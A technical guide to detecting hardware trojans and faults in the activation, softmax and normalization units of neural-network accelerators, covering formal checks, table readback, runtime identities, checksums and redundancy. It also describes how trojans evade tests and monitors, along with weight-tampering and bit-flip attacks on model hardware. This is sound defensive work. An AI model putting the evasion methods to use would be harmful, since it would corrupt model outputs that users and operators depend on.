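Accuracy fell by 0.90 to 82.84 percentage points. The smallest losses could be mistaken for ordinary variation, even in a test with many images. Raising one class on every fifth image reduces accuracy by about a fifth as much as raising it on every image.

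A counter next to a sigmoid table would cause the same problem for the checker. Running a hundred images without a reset would have exposed all the FINN-Tro versions that made large changes, but however many inputs the checker runs, a counter could be set to trigger after more.

A Trojan triggered by a signal from outside the unit is also hard to test for. The signal might come from a memory controller or a register that software writes to, so a sweep of the unit's own inputs would miss it. Some testing should therefore run in normal operation, with real models and active neighboring circuits. This makes detection more likely but does not guarantee it.

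### Examining the design itself

If the supplier provides the design files, the checker can look for such dependence directly. Formal verification uses a mathematical solver to decide whether a circuit can ever break a stated rule. The solver can treat a counter's value as unknown and consider all the possibilities together, so the check doesn't have to run until the counter reaches its limit.

For a scalar function, the first rule is that the design and the reference model give the same output for every input. The second is that nothing else influences the output. A checker can test the second rule with two copies of the same design:

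1. Give both copies the same approved tables and settings.
2. Let all their other memory elements start with any contents, which may differ between the copies.
3. Feed both the same input.
4. Ask the solver whether the outputs can differ once any unfinished earlier calculations have left the circuit.

A solver can check whether two copies of the unit, given the same input but different starting memory contents, can produce different outputs. If they can't, the unit's history doesn't affect its output. If they can, the solver produces an example that shows which memory elements are responsible. Some examples will be false alarms, because the solver may start from memory contents that the real circuit never reaches.

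*A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (2023) uses a similar comparison between two runs of the same design. It needs no trusted reference design and covers trigger sequences of any length. But it can't detect a wrong table entry, because the entry is the same in both copies. The sweep of all inputs finds such an entry, so the two checks complement each other.

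Softmax and normalization units legitimately store values while processing a row, such as the running maximum and the sum, but one row must not affect the next. A complete proof of this for a long row may be infeasible because large multiplications and divisions are hard for solvers to handle.

#### Following the wires

The checker can also trace which signals can reach the unit's output and where the unit's results go. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018) applied this idea to cipher circuits and detected twelve trojans that leaked secrets, some of which activated only after a particular sequence of inputs. In a nonlinear unit, only the input, the choice of function, the constants and the control signals should affect the result. Tracing would also reveal an extra wire that carries activations to an unexplained circuit, as in HAMLOCK.

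In *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network*, Chen, Huang and colleagues tried formal checks on a complete accelerator. Their circuit recognized handwritten digits with 99.64% accuracy. They built five trojans for it, each of which waits for a particular input sequence and then a number of clock cycles before activating. Three replaced some or all of the pixels on their way to the multipliers, reducing accuracy to 96.96%, 45.42% or 11.4%. A fourth replaced the weights, reducing accuracy to 6.32%. The fifth leaked the weights and left accuracy unchanged.

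Seven days of simulation with random images did not activate any of the five trojans. Chen and colleagues then used a formal tool to check whether data could reach the multipliers without coming from memory, and whether the stored weights could reach the outside without passing through the calculation. The tool found all five trojans, in 0.3 seconds on average.

The contrast is impressive, but the researchers wrote both the trojans and the rules, and the rules covered exactly the paths that the trojans altered. The 0.3 seconds also exclude the time needed to think of the right rule for an unknown trojan. None of the five trojans was in an activation circuit, so the study is better evidence for the method than for any detection rate in nonlinear units.

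#### Memory elements without a purpose

A trojan that waits before acting has to store its progress, so counting the memory elements is a simple check. A fixed sigmoid circuit needs registers for the numbers passing through it and perhaps a few for settings, and the designer should be able to account for every register.

Saha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *VeriChat* on a lookup table from the AES cipher. The table has 256 entries and replaces each byte with another, so it closely resembles a function table with 8-bit inputs. VeriChat is an AI assistant that answers questions about hardware security and runs free design tools on an uploaded file. It found seven flip-flops (one-bit memory elements) that a plain lookup table doesn't need. They belonged to a trojan that is triggered by a particular sequence of three bytes and then leaks the secret key one bit at a time through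 a status output.

The assistant then wrote a simulation using that sequence, and the key leaked. A formal check confirmed that the status output could break the rule against leaks, although the assistant needed three attempts to write a suitable rule. The trojan can leak the key without changing the table's outputs, so comparing those outputs with the reference, even for every three-byte sequence, would not have been enough without also monitoring the status output.

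Saha and colleagues had planted the trojan themselves. Some of the extra memory elements had telling names, including one that contained the word "trojan", which a real attacker would be unlikely to use. Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* points out that the demonstration doesn't show how well the tool would handle a new kind of attack. In a separate test of the tool's answers to security questions, an expert judged about one factual claim in eight to be wrong. An engineer can use such a tool to find suspicious places, but shouldn't accept a unit as safe because the tool finds nothing.

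The published figures for FINN-Tro suggest that counting flip-flops would have worked there too. The clean digit design used 20,012, and the altered versions had at least 1,432 more. In the larger network for photographs, the smallest increase was 686. Power consumption was no help, because the estimates for the altered designs differed from the clean ones by at most 11 milliwatts, and most were slightly lower.

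The flip-flop count is useful only when compared with a trusted count. If a buyer's copy of FINN were compromised, every build would contain the extra flip-flops, and the buyer would have no clean count. The buyer could get one by building the same network with a separately obtained copy of FINN.

### From the design file to the chip

A proof applies only to the file that the solver read. Later steps translate that file into logic cells, arrange the cells on the chip and manufacture it. A change at any of these steps can make the chip wrong even though the proof still holds for the original file. The checker should therefore examine the latest available version of the design, which for a programmable chip is the configuration file that the device loads.

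The checker can't repeat the proof on a manufactured chip but can repeat the sweep. For 16-bit inputs, the sweep takes a tenth of a second per chip, so testing 10,000 chips takes about 17 minutes plus handling. Testing every chip catches any always-on change the foundry made to a scalar function, even if it altered only some of the chips.

A change made at the foundry that acts only when triggered remains the hardest to detect. It appears in no design file, and the sweep may not trigger it. Inspection under an electron microscope can also miss it if the foundry uses look-alike cells such as those of Dorschel and colleagues. The buyer can then only judge how trustworthy the foundry is or keep checking the unit's results in use.

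### After the table is loaded

For a writable table, passing the acceptance test means only that the table was correct during the test. The driver may load another version at the next start, or an attacker may overwrite the table later.

An attacker can change values in memory quickly, as Eclypsium showed in October 2026 by tampering with model weights. Besides the disabled protections mentioned earlier, the attacker needs access to a data processing unit (a chip that helps run a data center) or a baseboard management controller (a small computer for managing servers remotely). According to Scripps News, the attack then takes less than a minute, and the user doesn't notice it. In one test, the altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

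Nvidia replied that the scenarios were not new to the industry and that strong memory protection can block the attack. Two outside experts found the results credible, and one considered the method essentially the same as other direct memory access attacks. A function table in ordinary memory would be vulnerable to the same kind of attack, but one in the accelerator's own registers might not be.

Memory can also change without anyone writing to it directly. In an attack called GPUHammer, researchers used electrical interference to flip bits in the memory of an Nvidia RTX A6000. A single flip can alter the exponent of a model's weight, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*. A similar flip in the highest exponent bit of a table entry would turn 0.5 into 32,768 in the common 16-bit floating-point format.

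The owner should therefore read back the table and its settings after every load and compare them with the approved version for that layer. For tables as small as NVDLA's, this takes very little work. If the hardware can lock the table, the owner should lock it before reading it back. Otherwise, somebody could change an entry between the check and the lock.

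## Checking results while the accelerator runs

A trigger can switch on a trojan weeks after a table is loaded, so reading the table back after loading can't reveal it. To catch such a trojan, the owner has to check results while the accelerator is running. Some checks test each result against a mathematical rule, some repeat the calculation on a second circuit, and others recompute a small sample of results elsewhere.

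Most published checks are designed for random faults, such as a bit flipped by radiation. With a trojan, an attacker chooses the error, perhaps knowing the check, and the error can be permanent. A check that catches 97% of random bit flips doesn't therefore have a 97% chance of catching a trojan, and it might catch a particular change every time or never.

### Mathematical identities

Ahmadi, Aghapour and colleagues (2026), in *MAED*, check activation functions with equations that a correct output has to satisfy. For a sigmoid output $y$, the equation is

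$$\frac{y}{1-y} = e^x$$

For an input of 2, $y$ is 0.881 and both sides are 7.39. The laser fault of Breier and colleagues changes $y$ to 0.119. The left side then falls to 0.135 while the right side stays at 7.39, so the check raises an alarm.

MAED saves work by reusing numbers that the unit has already calculated. The unit calculates $e^{-x}$ from a series whose terms are $1$, $x$, $x^2/2$, $x^3/6$ and so on, with alternating signs. Adding the same terms with plus signs gives $e^x$ for the comparison.

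The left side of the tanh equation simplifies to $-y$, so the equation tests whether the unit's output for $-x$ is the negative of its output for $x$.

For ReLU, the unit evaluates the function for both $x$ and $-x$ and adds the results. The sum should be zero only if $x$ is zero. This check catches the laser fault that forces a ReLU's output to zero, but not a fault that returns ten times the correct value, because it only tests whether the sum is zero. It would usually miss the ReLU6 trojan of Sun and colleagues too. Comparing the output directly with the input is just as easy and finds all of these errors.

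Ahmadi and colleagues simulated faults in the series terms, with 1,000 runs for each setting and inputs between −3 and 3. They give no detection rates for ReLU.

| Simulated fault | Detected, sigmoid | Detected, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Bits flipped or stuck | 97–99.9% | 94–99.2% |
| One term skipped | 93% | 92.9% |
| Six terms skipped | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| One term replaced by a random number | 92% | 94.6% |
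| Six terms replaced by random numbers | 99.5% | 99.2% |

Many of the flipped bits hardly changed the output, so some of the misses were probably harmless.

The simulation used at least 30 terms and 64-bit numbers, which allowed a tolerance of $10^{-14}$ or less. The version on a programmable chip uses only five terms and 32-bit numbers. If those terms run from $x$ to $x^5/120$, the two sides of the check in a clean circuit are 2.73 and 2.72 at an input of 1, but 15.0 and 7.27 at an input of 2. The chip version would need a very wide tolerance to avoid false alarms, so the simulated detection rates don't apply to it.

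The overhead of the checks depends on the platform. On the programmable chip, the sigmoid check added 1.3% more logic cells and raised the calculation time from 7 to 9 clock cycles, an increase of 29%, although the paper's summary gives about 20%. On a microcontroller, the sigmoid check took 0.13% more cycles, while the ReLU check doubled the time. In a complete small network running in software, inference took 56% longer with protected sigmoids, 52% longer with tanh and 11% longer with ReLU.

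#### Errors that keep the symmetry

A simpler sigmoid check tests whether the outputs for $x$ and $-x$ add up to 1. It cannot detect the alteration in the PLAN unit, which calculates its result for −2 by subtracting its result for 2 from 1. The outputs for 2 and −2 are 0.625 and 0.375, which add up to 1. Any unit that calculates its outputs for negative inputs this way passes the check, whatever its table contains.

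MAED's equations miss some of the same errors. When the series terms are shared, the sigmoid equation holds exactly when the calculated values of $e^x$ and $e^{-x}$ multiply to 1, and in that case the two sigmoid outputs also add to 1. The tanh equation is also a symmetry test.

A single wrong coefficient usually breaks the symmetry. If the unit used 0.6 instead of 0.5 for the $x^2$ term, the product at an input of 2 would be 4.17 instead of 1. But if the series circuit received $2x$ instead of $x$, both sides of the sigmoid equation would be $e^4$, so the check would pass even though the output was 0.982 instead of 0.881. The simulated faults affected individual terms, so the detection rates don't cover this case.

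Comparing $y/(1-y)$ with an exponential from an independent source would remove the blind spot. For the altered PLAN unit at an input of 2, the fraction is 1.67, far from the exponential's 7.39. However, the fraction also magnifies ordinary approximation errors. A clean PLAN unit gives 7 at an input of 2, but 31 instead of 54.6 at an input of 4, and at 5 the fraction's denominator is zero. For such a unit, it is better to compare $y$ itself with the reference model's output.

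### Sums and variances of whole rows

Checking that softmax weights add up to 1 takes little more than an adder and a comparator. The check detects two of the softmax faults described earlier, a wrong reciprocal and a score missing from the sum, but not the altered exp(0) or the halved differences. It also doesn't detect correct weights in the wrong positions.

For layer normalization, the outputs before γ and β are applied should have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1. RMS normalization guarantees only that the mean square is 1. The table shows what these checks would measure for the vector 1, 2, 3, 6.

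| Fault | Mean (should be 0) | Mean square (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Reciprocal square root twice too large | 0 | 4 |
| Last deviation missing from the variance | 0 | 2.8 |
| ε of 1 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Mean of 2 instead of 3, variance from the deviations | 0.47 | 1 |
| Reciprocal square root with the wrong sign | 0 | 1 |
| Last input changed to 60 before the unit | 0 | 1 |

Layer normalization needs checks on both the mean and the mean square, because a wrong mean can leave the mean square correct. Neither check detects a reversed sign, which a Newton circuit can produce from a bad first guess. Comparing the sign of one output with the sign of the corresponding input's deviation from the mean would catch it. The unit applies γ and β after the point of measurement, so the owner has to read those values back separately to check them.

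Long vectors hide isolated errors. If one of 4,096 normalized elements is 1 instead of 0, the mean square changes by only about 0.0002.

The tolerance has to suit the circuit. Choi and colleagues define a normalization unit's error as the gap between 1 and the standard deviation of its outputs. In the earlier integer example, a correct I-BERT unit returned values 3.2% too large. A 1% limit would flag that clean unit, while a 5% limit would miss a small malicious change of scale. The checker can find a suitable limit by running the reference model on the owner's data.

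The acceptance test that rescales a vector also works during operation. It relies on a property shown in *Layer Normalization* (2016), which proposed the function. Doubling the vector is a poor choice because it changes a variance of 3.5 to 14, which is 4 × 3.5. A unit with range reduction then uses the same constant both times and repeats the same error. Tripling gives 31.5, or 16 × 1.97, which uses a different part of the approximation. Each test takes a second pass through the unit, so it makes more sense to test a sample of rows than all of them.

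### Redundant circuits

Sun and colleagues tested two ways of protecting their image accelerators with extra processing elements. One adds two replicas of each selected element and takes the majority result. The selected elements are all the ReLU6 elements, the element that chooses the class, and the central max-pooling elements.

The other scheme adds two test elements for each type of circuit. They repeat the work of the existing elements, one element per clock cycle, and a spare replaces any element that gives a different result. The scheme also covers the border max-pooling elements, because they have the same structure as the central ones.

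For each version, the researchers assumed that the attacker puts one trojan wherever it still does the most damage.

| Protection | Extra area | Misclassified images | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | None |
| Selected elements in triplicate | 6–10% | 9–14% | Immediate |
| Elements checked in turn | 0.2–0.4% | 5–14% | 52–148 clock cycles per round |

The networks misclassify 4 to 9% of images even without a trojan. The other errors come from parts that the schemes leave unprotected. With triplication, most results match those for a trojan in a border max-pooling element. With checking in turn, they match those for a trojan in convolution or batch normalization, where the tested trojans did little damage.

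Triplicating everything would take far more area. Sun and colleagues report 99% more area for voting on all elements, but that is the size of one additional copy. Triplication requires two, which should add closer to 200%.

Checking elements in turn works well against a trojan that stays on, because one round reaches every protected element, but it is weak against brief effects. ShuffleNet's accelerator has 144 ReLU6 elements to check, so if a trojan altered one element's output for a single clock cycle, the chance of that element being checked during that cycle would be less than 1%.

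#### Copies from one source

Both schemes assume that the attacker alters only one element. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that voting fails if a trojan is in an element and one of its replicas, or in the voting circuit. Each protected element would need four replicas to withstand two altered elements.

Adding replicas doesn't help if they all share a faulty design. Three copies of the altered PLAN unit all return 0.625 for an input of 2, so the voting circuit accepts that value. The same happens if three good circuits load the same wrong table. A trigger that depends on the input can also activate the Trojan in every copy at once, because all the copies receive the same number.

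Copies from independent suppliers are a better safeguard. A PLAN circuit with the wrong intercept would return 0.625, while a correct function table from another supplier would return about 0.881. But clean versions of these two circuits also differ by up to about 0.02, so the comparison needs a tolerance. That tolerance would hide the intercept change of 1/128 described in the acceptance-test example.

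Running the same calculation twice on one circuit detects temporary faults but never a wrong constant, and it adds considerable time. *FT-Transformer* reports that repeating softmax added 62.5% to the attention time in a medium-sized configuration and 30.6% in a large one.

### Checksums for attention

A checksum can verify a matrix product without repeating the multiplication. To check $C = AB$, the accelerator multiplies the column sums of $A$ by the row sums of $B$ and adds up the results. The total should equal the sum of all elements in $C$, apart from rounding. *V-ABFT* (2026) calculates tighter tolerances for this rounding, and *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) tests a simpler limit on the size of the results. Both methods address linear operations and leave the nonlinear unit unchecked.

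Older protection for attention also focuses on extreme values. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes ATTNChecker as correcting infinities and invalid numbers. A softmax weight of 0.311 that should have been 0.644 is a finite, valid number, so it falls outside that description.

#### One checksum for the whole operation

Titopoulos and colleagues extended the checksum across softmax. For one query, it compares two totals:

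$$\sum_j o_j = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

Here $o_j$ are the elements of the attention output, $w_k$ are the softmax weights and $r_k$ is the sum of the elements in value vector $k$. The accelerator treats $r_k$ as an extra element of the value vector, so the existing calculation also produces the right-hand side.

If the scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the value vectors are (1, 2), (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4), the vectors' element sums are 3, 3, 4 and 4. With the correct weights, the sum of the output elements and the weighted sum of these element sums are both 3.119. An error in one output element changes the first total but not the second, so the check detects it.

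Suppose exp(0) is 0.25 instead of 1. Both totals still agree, at 3.231, because the output and the checksum use the same wrong exponentials. A wrong sum of exponentials also goes undetected, because it divides both totals. The checksum therefore covers the path through softmax but doesn't test whether the exponential is correct.

Titopoulos and colleagues report that the check detected 97 to 99% of 10,000 simulated bit flips per setting and missed 0.3 to 0.5%. The rest hit the checker and caused false alarms. The check increased area by at most 5.3% and energy use by at most 1.9%. This detection rate seems too high for the algorithm, since a flipped bit in a stored query should also change both totals in the same way and so go undetected. The researchers may have compared the checksum with the result of a fault-free run.

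#### Testing the exponential

*FT-Transformer*, a software method for GPUs, does test the exponential. It uses the rule that the product of exponentials equals the exponential of the summed inputs. For the distances 0, −1, −2 and −3 from the maximum, the sum is −6, so the product should be $e^{-6}$, or 0.00248. With exp(0) stored as 0.25, the product is only 0.00062, so the check catches the change that the attention checksum misses.

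The rule also holds for exponentials with the wrong base. If the unit halves all the distances, the product and the exponential of the halved sum are both 0.0498, so the check passes even though the first weight is 0.455 instead of 0.644. The comparison also becomes useless if both numbers are too small to represent. In 32-bit arithmetic, that happens at the latest when the distances in a group add up to less than about −104.

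For the sum of exponentials, the program only checks that the value falls within a range. If the four scores arrive in two blocks, with 2 and 1 in the first, any sum between 1.135 and 4 passes. The correct sum is 1.553, so the weights could be anywhere from 39% to 137% of their correct size. The attention output would then have the wrong length, although the paper argues that such errors preserve the order of the weights, which matters most for attention.

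On an A100 GPU, the complete method increased attention time by an average of 13.9%. Its softmax checks detected 97.2% of injected errors, but their false-alarm rate of 5.9% makes an individual alarm too unreliable to treat as evidence of tampering. The design also assumes that only one random error occurs at a time.

*TrainSDC* (2026) detects faults during training by repeating the calculations that produce the queries and keys and by monitoring the network's values for unusual growth. It detected 71% of injected forward faults in one small Llama model and 63% in a Qwen model, with one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. It detected all the faults in the protected queries and keys. Of the 797 faults it missed, 135 were in the attention weights, the output of softmax.

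### Recomputing samples elsewhere

The most general check is to record some of the unit's inputs and outputs, then recalculate the outputs with the reference model on another processor and compare. The function does not need symmetry or any other special property, and the comparison needs no tolerance if the reference model is bit-exact.

Small samples are often enough to detect an always-on change. If 1% of activations fall in the altered range, 300 random samples have a 95% chance of including one. If one in a million does, the same chance requires three million samples, but the large transformer from the earlier example computes that many activations in only nine tokens.

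Triggered trojans are harder to detect because they may act on only a few requests. Suppose the owner fully recomputes 1% of requests, chosen at random. Each wrong result then has a 1% chance of being caught, so the first one caught is, on average, the 100th. This may be acceptable for a system that drafts text, but not for one that steers a car.

The samples must be unpredictable, since a trojan could be designed to behave correctly on any that are predictable. The owner should use random numbers from outside the chip to choose which requests to check, and only after the accelerator has delivered its results. The samples should also cover every physical copy of the unit.

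A checker cannot always read the nonlinear unit's inputs, because some accelerators pass sums directly from the multipliers to that unit without storing them. In that case, the checker has to start from the last stored values and redo the multiplication as well, adding the products in the same order as the accelerator.

Recomputing results on a different accelerator is faster than recomputing them in software, but the two chips' approximations may differ and require a tolerance in the comparison. Two chips of the same model avoid that difference, but they share any trojan in their design.

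A small second network can reduce the computation needed to check results. Ahmadi and colleagues cite DeepDyve, in which such a network approximates the main model's answers and flags large disagreements. They report a detection rate of 75 to 99% and an increase in running time of 6 to 37%. The second network should run on separate hardware, since a faulty nonlinear unit could distort both networks if they shared it. This check also can't identify which circuit caused a disagreement.

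### Monitors in reconfigurable logic

*Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (April 2026) proposes adding a small area of programmable logic to a fixed accelerator chip. The owner could use this logic to monitor calculations, make side-channel attacks harder and install fixes after delivery. The threats the proposal addresses include trojans and untrusted purchased designs.

For a nonlinear unit, this area could hold a second version of the function or a circuit that records random samples. The main advantage against a deliberate attacker is that the owner can load the monitor after manufacture and change it later, so the foundry doesn't know which check the chip will run.

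The monitor still depends on the wires that connect it to the unit. A trojan could escape detection by sending correct values to the monitor and wrong ones to the next layer, unless the owner also compares the final results from time to time. The monitor's configuration file also needs protection, because anyone who can replace it can remove the check.

The abstract describes an exploration of the idea and mentions no prototype or measurements. A buyer can't assume that such a monitor would fit into a particular chip, or use this proposal to estimate its detection rate or cost.

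### Choosing a combination

The methods differ most in how they handle a wrong constant that every copy of the unit shares.

| Method | One random fault | Wrong constant in every copy | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MAED* | Usually detects it | Misses it if the symmetry remains | 2 extra clock cycles for a sigmoid |
| Sum, mean and mean square | Detects large errors of scale or mean | Same | No measurement |
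| Three identical copies | Detects it in a protected element | Misses it | 6–10% area |
| Identical copies checked in turn | Usually misses it | Misses it | 0.2–0.4% area |
| Attention checksum | Usually detects it | Misses a wrong exponential | Up to 5.3% area |
| Product test in *FT-Transformer* | Usually detects it | Misses a wrong base | 13.9% of attention time for the whole method |
| Random samples and a reference model | Usually misses it | Detects it if the samples include affected inputs | Depends on the sample size |

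For a CNN chip, most of the useful checks are simple:

1. Read back the batch-normalization constants, or the weights that contain them, after every load.
2. Compare each ReLU or ReLU6 output with its input, using a circuit from a separate design source.
3. Let trusted software choose the class from the final scores. With 43 kinds of traffic sign, this takes 42 comparisons and bypasses the most damaging trojan in Sun and colleagues' experiment.
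4. Check the max-pooling elements in turn, with test elements from a separate source if possible.
5. Recompute random images in software, to cover convolution and any errors that the other checks miss.

If the chip also has a sigmoid or tanh table, the owner should compare randomly chosen outputs with the reference model rather than rely on symmetry.

A transformer chip needs more checks, mainly for its row-wise functions:

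1. Read back all activation tables, γ and β values and the settings around them after each load.
2. Check every GELU or SiLU output against its lower limit and its input, allowing for the approximation.
3. Check the sum of every softmax row, and the mean and mean square of every normalized vector. For RMS normalization, leave out the mean.
4. Add an attention checksum if random faults are also a concern, and the product test if the attention software allows it.
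5. Compare random inputs and outputs of every unit copy with the reference model, including long rows and large values.
6. Recompute complete requests at random on trusted hardware.

Attention software that works in blocks may never store the softmax weights. Appending a 1 to every value vector makes the sum of the weights appear in the output, but that sum is still 1 if a wrong exponential enters both the weighted total and the divisor. Steps 5 and 6 are therefore the main protection against a wrong exponential in such a program.

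The owner also needs a procedure for responding to alarms. Repeating the calculation helps tell a temporary fault from a permanent one. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that repeating the latest training step limited the damage from intermittent faults in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. If the same wrong result returns, the owner should move the work to a separately sourced chip or to software and keep the inputs for investigation. Small programmable systems may not have time for this. *Emulated Integrity Replica* (2026) warns that computing checksums on these systems can take longer than the time allowed for a result, and that checksums mainly detect errors without correcting them.

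An attacker who can alter the nonlinear unit may also be able to disable its alarm. The owner should therefore test the alarm from time to time by loading a wrong table entry while the accelerator is not serving users.
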